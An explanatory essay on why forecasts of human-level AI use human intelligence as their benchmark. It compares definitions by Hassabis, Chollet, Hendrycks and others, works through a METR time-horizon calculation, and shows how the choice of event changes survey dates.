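# Human intelligence as the benchmark in forecasts of machine intelligence

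## What a forecast of human-level AI compares machines with

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. An existence proof is a real example that shows something can be done. The remark appears in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Hassabis made the same point at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026, where he said he had studied neuroscience partly to understand "the only data point that we have that this is possible", according to the transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026).

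People who forecast when machines will match or overtake humans usually use the human mind as their benchmark, because they know of no other general intelligence. How well this reason justifies the choice depends on what the benchmark is for, and forecasters use it for several quite different purposes.

### What goes into a timeline forecast

A timeline forecast is a claim, usually with a probability, that a stated level of AI will exist by a stated date. Hassabis has made several. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he predicted AGI in about 2030, plus or minus a year. By October he expected it within two to three years, which Kanchwala (2026) took to mean roughly 2028 or 2029 in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

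Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability across tasks. Definitions differ, and Hassabis's requires all the cognitive abilities that people have. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, and it caught on in the 2000s as a name for something more flexible than a program that wins at one game. "Human-level AI" is a looser phrase for AI that matches people at some range of tasks, and it has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which people and which tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, was above human level at the game when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

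To predict a date, a forecaster needs to define an event, measure how far today's systems are from it, and estimate how fast they are progressing on that measure.

The choice of which event to forecast can affect the date more than any later step in the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from the same large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. A newspaper could have reported either date as the one when AI overtakes us, though they are 69 years apart.

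The distance and the rate are easiest to see in a worked case. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure known as the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. In December 2025, as Sarma and colleagues record, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, at nearly five hours. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite an estimate that the software tasks within reach of AI agents double in length about every seven months. Suppose the event is a system that completes, half the time, software projects that would take a skilled person four working weeks, or 160 hours. Then

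months remaining = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon).

Going from 5 hours to 160 hours is a factor of 32, or five doublings. These would take 35 months at seven months each, ending in November 2028, or 20 months at four months each, ending in August 2027. Newer models have gone well past five hours, so neither date is useful as a forecast now, but the calculation still illustrates two weaknesses. A modest change in the doubling time moves the date by 15 months. The calculation also covers only software, so it can't be used to estimate when a system will also be able to teach a class or settle an insurance claim.

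Some forecasters skip this calculation. In surveys and prediction markets, two of the methods that Sarma and colleagues review, people give a date or a probability directly. They may have a distance and a rate in mind, but they seldom have to state them.

### Computing to train a model and computing to run it

Many forecasts measure the distance to human-level AI in computing. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the total as a stock, like the water in a bath, and the rate as a flow, like the water coming out of the tap. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP per second (10¹⁵ operations per second) for a day (86,400 seconds) does 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. Writers often print the rate as "FLOPS" and the total as "FLOPs", so the two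 are easy to confuse.

An AI model uses computing at two stages, training and inference. During training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections so that it makes fewer mistakes. The first part of training, which uses the most computing, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The total FLOP used to produce the model is its training compute. During inference, people run the trained model, and each question uses a little more computing.

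Comparisons with the brain need to distinguish the compute used to train a model from the compute used to run it. The brain's processing speed, if it can be estimated, is a rate, and its natural counterpart is the FLOP/s a model needs while it runs. To convert that rate into training compute, a forecaster has to multiply it by a length of time, and so must decide whether the brain's training counts as a childhood, thirty years of life, or the whole of evolution. These choices give very different totals. Bengio and colleagues also report that many recent gains have come from letting models work for longer on each question, so training compute alone no longer determines how capable a system will be in use.

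### Four uses of the human case

When Manyika asks what AGI means to him, Hassabis replies that it is a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He calls this a critical reference point because the brain is the only existence proof of general intelligence, and adds that nobody will know for sure that a system is fully general until it can match everything the brain is known to do. He therefore uses the brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible, as the definition of AGI and as the test for it. The evidence is meant to justify the definition and the test, but it is far from obvious that it can.

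A forecaster can use the human case

- as evidence that general intelligence is possible;
- as the definition of the goal;
- as a source for an estimate of how much computing the goal requires;
- as the unit in which to measure progress.

"Humans are the only valid benchmark" is a different claim in each of these roles.

When forecasts use human intelligence as evidence, they treat it as the only known example of general intelligence. That would stop being true once a machine qualified, and some think one already has. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) mentions two publications that claim AGI has already arrived. Whether a single example can support any particular date is a separate question.

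Forecasters choose to define their target by the human mind, so calling that definition the "only valid" one implies that every other choice is defective. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think the human benchmark is itself defective. In their view, people specialize in the abilities evolution selected for, and feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet a program that plays far better is not particularly hard to write. They would rather aim for AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important, including things people cannot do at all. Hassabis has replied that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that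 real people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

This dispute has little bearing on the brain as an existence proof. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of remarkable things. One can therefore accept the brain as proof that such abilities are possible and still reject it as the target for AI.

Human intelligence can be the right definition of the goal even if the brain is a poor guide to how much computing AI needs. Forecasters who base estimates of AI training compute on biological quantities are using what the field calls biological anchors, after Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which Sarma and colleagues list among the models that shape expectations about AI. But brains do not do floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain is a rough translation, as *Estimating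 the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) concedes before adopting the unit anyway. A forecaster can define the goal as matching a human adult, distrust every such figure, and work from the record of AI systems instead.

Units of measurement are even more independent. Engineers rate engines in horsepower, although no one needed a horse to prove that engines were possible, and no one expects an engine to resemble a horse. Human working time could similarly be the most convenient measure of an AI system, even if the system's abilities looked nothing like a person's. Using people as the standard does affect how those abilities look, however. Researchers often call AI abilities "jagged", meaning far above people at some tasks and below them at others, and Scientific American points out that machines look uneven because we measure them against ourselves. People would also look uneven if they were measured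 against something else.

Forecasters often shift between treating human intelligence as an example, a goal and a measure without saying so. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It gives the reason that humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence", then adapts human psychological tests as the measure. This approach is reasonable, but the existence of one example does not by itself show that the example should be the goal, or that tests designed for people will measure the same abilities in a machine.

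### The claim under test

The test case from here on is the claim that *AI able to do all the cognitive work of an ordinary educated adult will exist before 1 January 2030.* As of December 2026, that deadline is a little over three years away.

A forecast of human-level AI, by definition, sets human intelligence as the goal. The definition leaves open how much knowledge of the brain can help predict the date, and whether progress towards the goal has to be measured in human terms throughout.

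Hassabis's forecasts are relevant to the claim, but they concern a harder achievement. His June range, 2029 to 2031, began before the deadline and ended after it, while his October range falls entirely within it. He has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. No ordinary educated adult would pass this test. If Hassabis's AGI arrives by the deadline, the claim will very probably come true too, but it could also come true years before his AGI arrives. Kanchwala cites a January 2025 projection by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, that in two or three years AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". This standard is higher than the claim's in one respect, because AI would have to outperform almost everyone rather than an ordinary adult, and lower in another,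 because "almost all tasks" allows some exceptions.

Before anyone can judge the claim, several things need settling.

- Who is the ordinary educated adult? Hendrycks and colleagues mean abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, and expressly exclude the pooled knowledge of all such people. A system could match one graduate and fall well short of a firm that employs a hundred.
- What is cognitive work? Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch, which fits the claim. They also leave out specialised know-how with economic value, and there the fit is worse, because "work" suggests things that employers pay for.
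- How strictly should one read "all"? On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, which gives equal weight to ten areas of cognition, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 but got nothing for storing new long-term memories. A model could raise its total a long way and keep that hole. Under a strict reading one such hole makes the claim false, and most jobs do involve remembering last week.
- Must a single system do everything, or may a user pick a different one for each task?
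- How much human help may the system have? *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out what anyone who claims AGI ought to declare, faults the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues for not stating whether performance in response to prompts is enough. An adult at work often has to notice unasked that something needs doing.
- How reliable must it be? Early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour, while METR's figure for success half the time was nearly five hours. Newer models may account for part of that gap, but much of it probably comes from the difference between "reliably" and "half the time".
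- What does it mean for the system to exist, and who decides? It might sit unreleased in a laboratory, or cost more to run than the adult's salary. Microsoft and OpenAI have met a version of this problem in their own contract, where certain rights depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. As Scientific American reports, they agreed in October 2025 that a panel of experts must verify any such declaration. The claim has no panel, so whoever puts a probability on it has to say what evidence would settle the matter on 1 January 2030.

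## Whether humans are the only standard of intelligence available

The claim about 2030 uses an ordinary educated adult as its standard. Some researchers think any workable measure of intelligence has to use some kind of human standard. Others think that doing so is a mistake because it gives AI research too narrow a goal. Leading writers on both sides agree that human intelligence is fairly specialised, but they disagree about what follows from that.

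### The case for an openly human-centred measure

The most careful case for the human standard starts by separating intelligence from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet points out that developers can give a program almost any amount of skill at one task, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. When a person plays a hard game well, we can infer that the person is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but we can't infer the same about a machine that acquired the skill in a completely different way.

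Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. The comparison only makes sense over a stated range of tasks, and this is where people come in. The argument runs roughly like this:

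1. A system can be an efficient learner only over some range of tasks, because no learner does well on every conceivable problem.
2. Only somebody's values can make one range of tasks matter more than another.
3. At present, the tasks that matter to people are the only range we can meaningfully assess.
4. We should therefore measure artificial intelligence against human intelligence.

Chollet supports the idea of a limited range with an analogy to physical fitness. If we tested many people at sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, the results would correlate, so we could sensibly talk about general fitness. Yet even the fittest person could not survive unaided on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are excellent at navigation puzzles in two dimensions, worse in three and hopeless in four. They are good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points,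 but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest.

Chollet's restriction to human tasks applies only "at this time". He accepts that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and have value, and he sees no reason why human learning efficiency should be an upper limit.

The argument also has a gap, because a task can matter to people without being scored against human performance. Biologists care about the shapes of proteins, for example, and they can score a program's predictions against shapes measured in a laboratory, regardless of how well a person would have guessed.

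Chollet brings in human performance because a fair comparison of learning efficiency requires both learners to start with similar knowledge. Developmental psychologists have a rough list of what people start with: an understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet built ARC, a set of grid puzzles, to assume nothing beyond this list. But Chollet also notes that this knowledge is evolutionarily ancient and that many other species share it, especially other primates. It would be a reasonable starting point for a test even if humans were one intelligent species among dozens. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more practical worry that a definition tied so tightly to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

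Chollet's argument is a strong reason to test machines on tasks that people care about, but a weaker reason to score them against human performance.

### The argument from the only example

A simpler argument is that we have to use humans as the standard because no other is available. Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject the human standard, attribute this argument to two groups of researchers. They are right about one group, Hendrycks and colleagues, who give this reason and write that "we must look to" humans.

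Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into "Levels of AGI", rank systems against percentiles of skilled adults but do not argue that humans are the only standard available. They think the success of AI architectures that don't learn as people do suggests that benchmarks based on the brain are not strictly necessary, and they allow that the most advanced systems might have skills no human has, such as communicating with animals. They want tests to cover tasks that people value, which is close to Chollet's reason. Goldfeder and colleagues also credit them with a definition of AGI based on economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues had quoted from OpenAI's charter and criticised.

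In a later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason. They call human capabilities "a key reference point" because a machine that had all of them would be a historic milestone and extremely useful. They also think some parts of human cognition will probably turn out to be irrelevant to machines.

That leaves Hendrycks and colleagues, along with Hassabis, as the people who actually argue from uniqueness. Spelled out, the argument is:

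1. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence.
2. A standard for something has to come from the known examples of it.
3. The standard for general intelligence therefore has to come from humans.

A parable in the cognitive scientist Robert French's 1990 paper *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* shows what is wrong with the idea that standards have to come from known examples. French imagines a northern island whose inhabitants know of only one flying animal, the seagull. Two of the island's philosophers try to define flight. They reject moving through the air as a definition because a thrown pebble does that, and they reject staying up because clouds do that. They agree instead to watch a seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens, and to accept that the machine flies only if they can't tell which is which. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats would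 all fail this test.

French criticised Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. French argued that a machine could pass only if it had experienced the world as people do, and that the test can therefore detect human intelligence but not intelligence in general.

Seagulls were indeed the only flyers the islanders knew, but the islanders mistakenly included every trait of the seagull in their standard for flight. With a single example and no theory of flight, they could not tell that flying requires lift but not flapping.

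The test by Hendrycks and colleagues runs some of the same risk. It checks for the separate abilities that psychologists find in people, so that a machine can't score well by relying on "compensatory strategies". This is reasonable because a trick that works on one task may fail on the next. But a tenth of the total score is for hearing, including the ability to keep a musical beat. A graduate who has been deaf from birth would lose most of those points, and nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. Morris and colleagues warn that psychological tests designed for people may not be valid for machines.

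French's parable is not an objection to every use of people as a standard. Suppose the islanders had asked whether a machine could get to the mainland as fast as a seagull. An aeroplane would have passed easily, regardless of how it flew. The seagull would still have set the pass mark, but the test would have measured results rather than likeness to a seagull. The claim about 2030 can work the same way, provided its judges give full credit for work done by unfamiliar methods.

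### Whether people are general at all

More radical critics deny that people have general intelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made this case in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) and again in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. People don't meet this definition, because programs can already do things that no unaided person seems able to learn, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or telling from an image of the retina whether somebody smokes. Yampolskiy suggests showing that a task is beyond human ability by estimating whether a person would need more than 120 years to learn it.

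Yampolskiy also borrows a thought experiment from LeCun, in which somebody cuts the roughly one million nerve fibres that run from each of an infant's eyes to the brain and reconnects them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other children, because the visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the scene. Nobody has run this experiment, so the outcome is a guess. It still illustrates well how a built-in assumption that makes learning fast in our world can make it very slow in a scrambled one.

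These examples are convincing, but the argument depends mostly on Yampolskiy's definition. By that definition, a dog isn't general because it can't learn chess, and people aren't general either if a dog can learn to follow a scent they can't smell. Yampolskiy also accepts that the definition makes AGI and superintelligence the same thing. A forecaster can agree with all of this and conclude only that "AGI" is a bad name for what most forecasts are about, and the claim about 2030 doesn't use the term.

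Goldfeder and colleagues make a related complaint that people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. They argue, for example, that we call Magnus Carlsen good at chess only because we compare him with other people.

Chess has a standard of skill that doesn't depend on humans. Ratings depend only on who beats whom, so even programs that have only played each other can have them. Humans are therefore not the only valid standard of skill at a particular task. This doesn't settle much about general intelligence, because somebody rating breadth would have to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts.

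### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a piece of mathematics. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved what they called the No Free Lunch theorem for optimisation, which is the search for the best option among many. For any two search methods *a*₁ and *a*₂ that never try the same option twice,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

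where each sum runs over every possible problem *f* of a given size, and *d* is the series of results the method has seen after *m* tries. In words, if every possible problem counts equally, all search methods do equally well on average, including random search.

A similar result holds for learning, as a small case shows. Three boxes each contain a red or a blue ball, so there are eight possible arrangements. You open two boxes and guess the colour in the third. Whatever you see, two arrangements are still possible, one with red in the third box and one with blue, and your guess is right in only one of them. Any rule for guessing is therefore right in exactly four of the eight arrangements, whether the rule is "guess the colour I saw last" or "guess the opposite".

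Now suppose that whoever fills the boxes always uses three balls of the same colour. "Guess the colour I saw last" is then always right, and "guess the opposite" is always wrong. The first rule works because it contains an assumption that happens to be true of the world.

The no free lunch theorem shows that a learner can do better than chance only if its assumptions suit the problems it meets. People, like any possible machine, must therefore be specialised relative to the set of all possible problems, so the theorem is no reason to prefer another standard to the human one.

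The theorem also gives little support to Goldfeder and colleagues' further view that specialised AI systems will beat broad ones. It averages over all possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern to find. As Chollet points out, the problems that matter in our universe, with its particular laws of physics, are not spread evenly over that set. One broad method could beat another on nearly all of the problems that come up, and could beat many specialists as well.

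Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less energy for each task as the number of tasks grows. This would be decisive if learning one task never helped with another. But they acknowledge that training on several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share structure and harm it when the tasks conflict. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger. They cite AlphaFold, a program built specifically to predict protein shapes, as a success for specialisation. It was, but one example can't show that specialised systems generally perform better.

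Yampolskiy makes the opposite mistake when he suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing between them. The rule for choosing is itself part of the method, so the combination does no better than any of its parts when performance is averaged over every possible problem.

Chollet and Goldfeder et al. therefore give opposite advice based on the same mathematics. Chollet argues that anyone measuring intelligence has to specify the tasks, and that human tasks are the ones we know how to specify. Goldfeder et al. argue that calling humans general is misleading and that aiming to match them is unambitious.

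In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that whether a system counts as AGI depends on a family of tasks, how often each one comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources, and that the question has no answer unless all four are specified. Majumdar dismisses "human-level intelligence" as a "sociological comparison", because people differ so much and no agreed set of tasks exists. That criticism is fair when the phrase is used alone, but the claim about 2030 is meant to be a sociological comparison, and a forecaster can meet the objection by specifying which adults, what work and what resources it covers.

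### General intelligence and universal intelligence

In an exchange on X in December 2025, Hassabis replied to LeCun that this view of people confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned into a formal measure, is the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis was defending a weaker ability, to learn any computable task given unlimited resources. His comparison was with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which can run any program with unlimited memory and running time.

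Being able to learn anything is different from being good at everything. But assuming unlimited resources makes the claim of generality too easy to satisfy. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited memory and time, yet few people would say it was as general as a brain. People are impressive because they learn so much in a few years from relatively few examples, and the comparison with a Turing machine leaves that out.

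Goldfeder and colleagues make much the same point when they answer that real people have too little time and memory. They also doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. A rough calculation shows how tight the limits are. A hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰, so a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for each combination without any pattern is a table with that many entries. Almost all possible rules are like this, and no brain could store one.

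But no computer could store it either, and nobody would want one to. People are hopeless at nearly all the problems in the count only because it includes a vast number that nothing could solve. An estimate of how many *useful* and *learnable* problems are beyond people would help to settle the dispute, but neither side has one.

Hassabis and LeCun can both be right, because they mean different sets of tasks and different amounts of resources. The claim about 2030 is about the cognitive work of an educated adult, so it doesn't depend on how their disagreement is settled.

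### Superhuman adaptable intelligence as a replacement

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast a system learns something new, because a list of skills could never be complete. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject the advice to benchmark against people. Programs that improve by playing against themselves can surpass human performance without imitating it, and tests built around people leave out anything people can't do.

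The proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues only partly replaces the human standard. Human performance is still the pass mark for every task that humans can do. For the remaining tasks, the standard depends on which ones are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't define usefulness. Measuring speed of learning doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide how good is good enough. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that human performance "can be a useful reference point during early development".

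Superhuman adaptable intelligence is also a much harder target than the one in the claim, since it means exceeding people at any task, not just matching an ordinary adult. Anyone forecasting it would probably be predicting a later event.

The emphasis on learning speed is still useful. An adult who changes employers gets used to new software, colleagues and procedures within weeks. A system that scored well on every familiar task but needed its developers to retrain it for each new office would not be doing all of that adult's work. Goldfeder and colleagues also expect teams of specialised systems to get the best results, and think that protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AIs. Such a team could make the claim true only if the judge allows a different system for each task.

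### Animals and other candidates

The argument from uniqueness fails if other general intelligences already exist. In *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), Shevlin, Vold and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to apply the same core set of mental resources to many different tasks. They see plenty of it in nature, for example in the memory and tool use of crows and their relatives. Chollet is more cautious and lists "humans and possibly other intelligent species" as the only examples of the broadest kind of generalisation.

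Psychologists use the term "general intelligence" differently again. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) explains that they use it to refer to a correlation. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Researchers have reported evidence of a similar factor in mice. Across 19 language models and five benchmarks, Krakauer found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation. He acknowledges that some of this may only reflect newer models being better than older ones at everything, or models having learned from overlapping data. A correlation between abilities also doesn't show how great the abilities are, so a general factor in mice wouldn't mean that mice are as intelligent as humans.

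Whether humans are the only example of intelligence depends on the definition. Many animals qualify if the definition requires only flexible behaviour across many tasks. Adding language and mathematics leaves only humans, but we chose those requirements by looking at humans.

Companies, markets and science as an institution might also serve as standards of intelligence. Chollet observes that they pursue goals and adapt to changing conditions, and that the only reason we don't call them intelligent is that they aren't enough like us. For some forecasts a company would be a better standard than a person, because it can design an aircraft, which no individual can do.

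Animals are harder to use as a standard. The mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection, is only fair to species with decent eyesight. A tool that suits an octopus's arm may be useless to a bird. An animal that understands a problem may still fail the test because it can't resist grabbing the food. Shevlin and colleagues describe the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition designed to get round these difficulties. AI agents explore a simulated physical world, then face unfamiliar tasks from animal research, such as getting past an obstacle or realising that a hidden object still exists. In 2019 Shevlin and colleagues judged AI to be far behind many animals. That judgement predates today's models, but the competition is still a working example of an intelligence test that doesn't use human scores.

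Comparing machines with animals would not help in judging the claim about 2030, because a system could outdo a crow at every task in the competition and still be unable to draw up a budget. Animals are more useful for showing what intelligence doesn't require. A bat would have shown French's islanders that flight doesn't require feathers. Likewise, if a species whose intelligence may have evolved separately from ours solves the same problem in a different way, our way of solving it is not essential.

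### From the only example to the only standard

Even if humans are the only known example of general intelligence, it doesn't follow that they are the only valid standard. That would also require showing that no theory or test of results could provide a standard by itself, and that we can tell which human features are essential to intelligence. Results already provide a standard for individual tasks, as chess ratings and protein measurements show. For breadth, no alternative is yet as usable as a comparison with people, and Chollet's "at this time" still seems about right. Nobody knows which human features are essential to intelligence.

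The purpose of a forecast is a much better reason to use the human standard than the uniqueness of human intelligence. Engineers who design prosthetic hands know other ways to grip, such as octopus arms and tweezers, but they compare their designs with the human hand because patients need to open doors and button shirts. Similarly, an educated adult is the right standard for the claim about 2030 because the claim is about work that educated adults do. This would be true even if we discovered other intelligent species. If a forecaster is mainly concerned about AI that can invent new drugs or weapons, the uniqueness of human intelligence is no reason to wait for a machine that can also keep a musical beat.

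Only failures that matter to the work should count against a system when judging the claim, so a system with no sense of rhythm could still make the claim true. Exceptional ability in other areas can't make up for failures that do matter. If a system can prove theorems no mathematician could prove but can't learn how a new employer wants the invoices filed, the claim might still be false.

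## Choosing the event to be dated

The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, includes predictions for the next twelve months. The last of the nine in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", with no definition. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will anyone score the AGI 2027 prediction?"), Lee (2026) asks how anyone could grade it. Benaich grades each year's predictions, and counts one with several conditions as true only if it meets all of them. By that standard, two of the previous ten came true, five partly did and three failed. But two people could agree on every fact about the AI of 2027 and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

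A checkable forecast has to specify which people the AI must match, at which tasks, whether it must also learn new tasks, and how cheaply and reliably it must work. Each of these choices can move the date by years.

### Which people

Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare AI companies' definitions of AGI in *Pathways to AGI* and point out that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average person or humanity as a whole. OpenAI's definition, for instance, requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most adults have never drafted a contract or designed a bridge, so a system could outperform a randomly chosen adult at both and still be useless to a law firm or an engineer.

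Shane Legg, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, deals with this by naming two events. On Google DeepMind: The Podcast, he defined minimal AGI as an agent that can do at least the kinds of thinking most people ordinarily do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. According to The Decoder, Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be the time needed to get from the level of typical people to that of the most gifted.

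Hassabis's test sets the benchmark at the level of a gifted human. A system trained only on what people knew in 1911 has to arrive at general relativity, so it can't pass by remembering the answer. The test would be awkward to run, because developers would have to train a new model on nothing written after 1911, and if it failed, the reason might be too little training text. The training data would also contain a good part of the solution, since by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. The main problem is that the test is a poor guide to ordinary work, because a system that passed might still make serious mistakes in running a payroll.

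### Which tasks, and how many of them

Forecasts that leave out physical work usually give an earlier date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could build a payment website from scratch by 2028, but expected it to be 17 years before AI could wire a new house.

Some people who define AGI by human abilities don't require it to have a body, without quite admitting that this is a choice. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that AGI already exists, starting from a definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They called the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story found this puzzling, since the definition was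 itself anthropocentric. It is simpler for forecasters to say outright that physical work doesn't count.

Requiring AI to do all human tasks, rather than most of them, can change the forecast date even more. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecast was a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by 2068).

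### Doing the work or learning to do it

Chen and colleagues also reject the objection that AI models need far more data than children do. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, where the rules stay the same, but the argument is less convincing for an office job, where much of what an employee needs to know is specific to the firm and changes every few months.

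Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term AGI early, sets a much higher standard than on-the-job learning. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser quotes him as expecting a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person, to have read far less and to learn much better. A forecaster who used this standard would be waiting for a different kind of machine, even if existing ones could do everybody's job.

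### Cost and reliability

Suppose an accountant costs an employer $50 an hour, and an AI system does the same work equally well for $100. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that work "better and more cheaply" than people, so this system would not count. It would count under the definition used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which allows up to five times the cost of human labour.

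Reliability matters most in long jobs. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), unless it notices and corrects its errors. People make mistakes too, so a fair requirement is that the system fails no more often than the people it is being compared with. Applying this requirement involves measuring how often those people fail.

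### Two questions about the same event

Grace and colleagues' survey shows that the dates people give may depend little on the event itself. They questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. One group dated "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another dated the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Respondents gave the first event even odds of happening by 2047 and the second by 2116.

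Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates for the two are so far apart, and their 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years. Both questions told people to "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the later date should not include the time businesses would need to adopt the machines. Some respondents may have ignored this instruction, or may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupation".

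The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before estimating when all jobs would be automated, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Answering those questions first probably made full automation harder to imagine.

Even the form of the question changed the answer. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to reach a given probability, the answers put even odds at 17 years. When they asked how probable it would be after a given number of years, the answers put even odds at 34 years. Rewording the question doubled the wait, so the researchers can't have had a firm date in mind, even though they know a great deal about AI.

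### Current forecasts side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defined AGI as a commercially available system that could "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", measured against employees' performance in 2025. The system had to do so on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform" and cost "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor". Even a careful definition can shift within a single document, as a footnote describes a harder event, beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

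Legg sees a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to The Decoder. His definition has hardly changed since an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, so his forecast is easier to follow over time.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, in The Decoder | An agent can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system has all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years, so about 2028–2029 |
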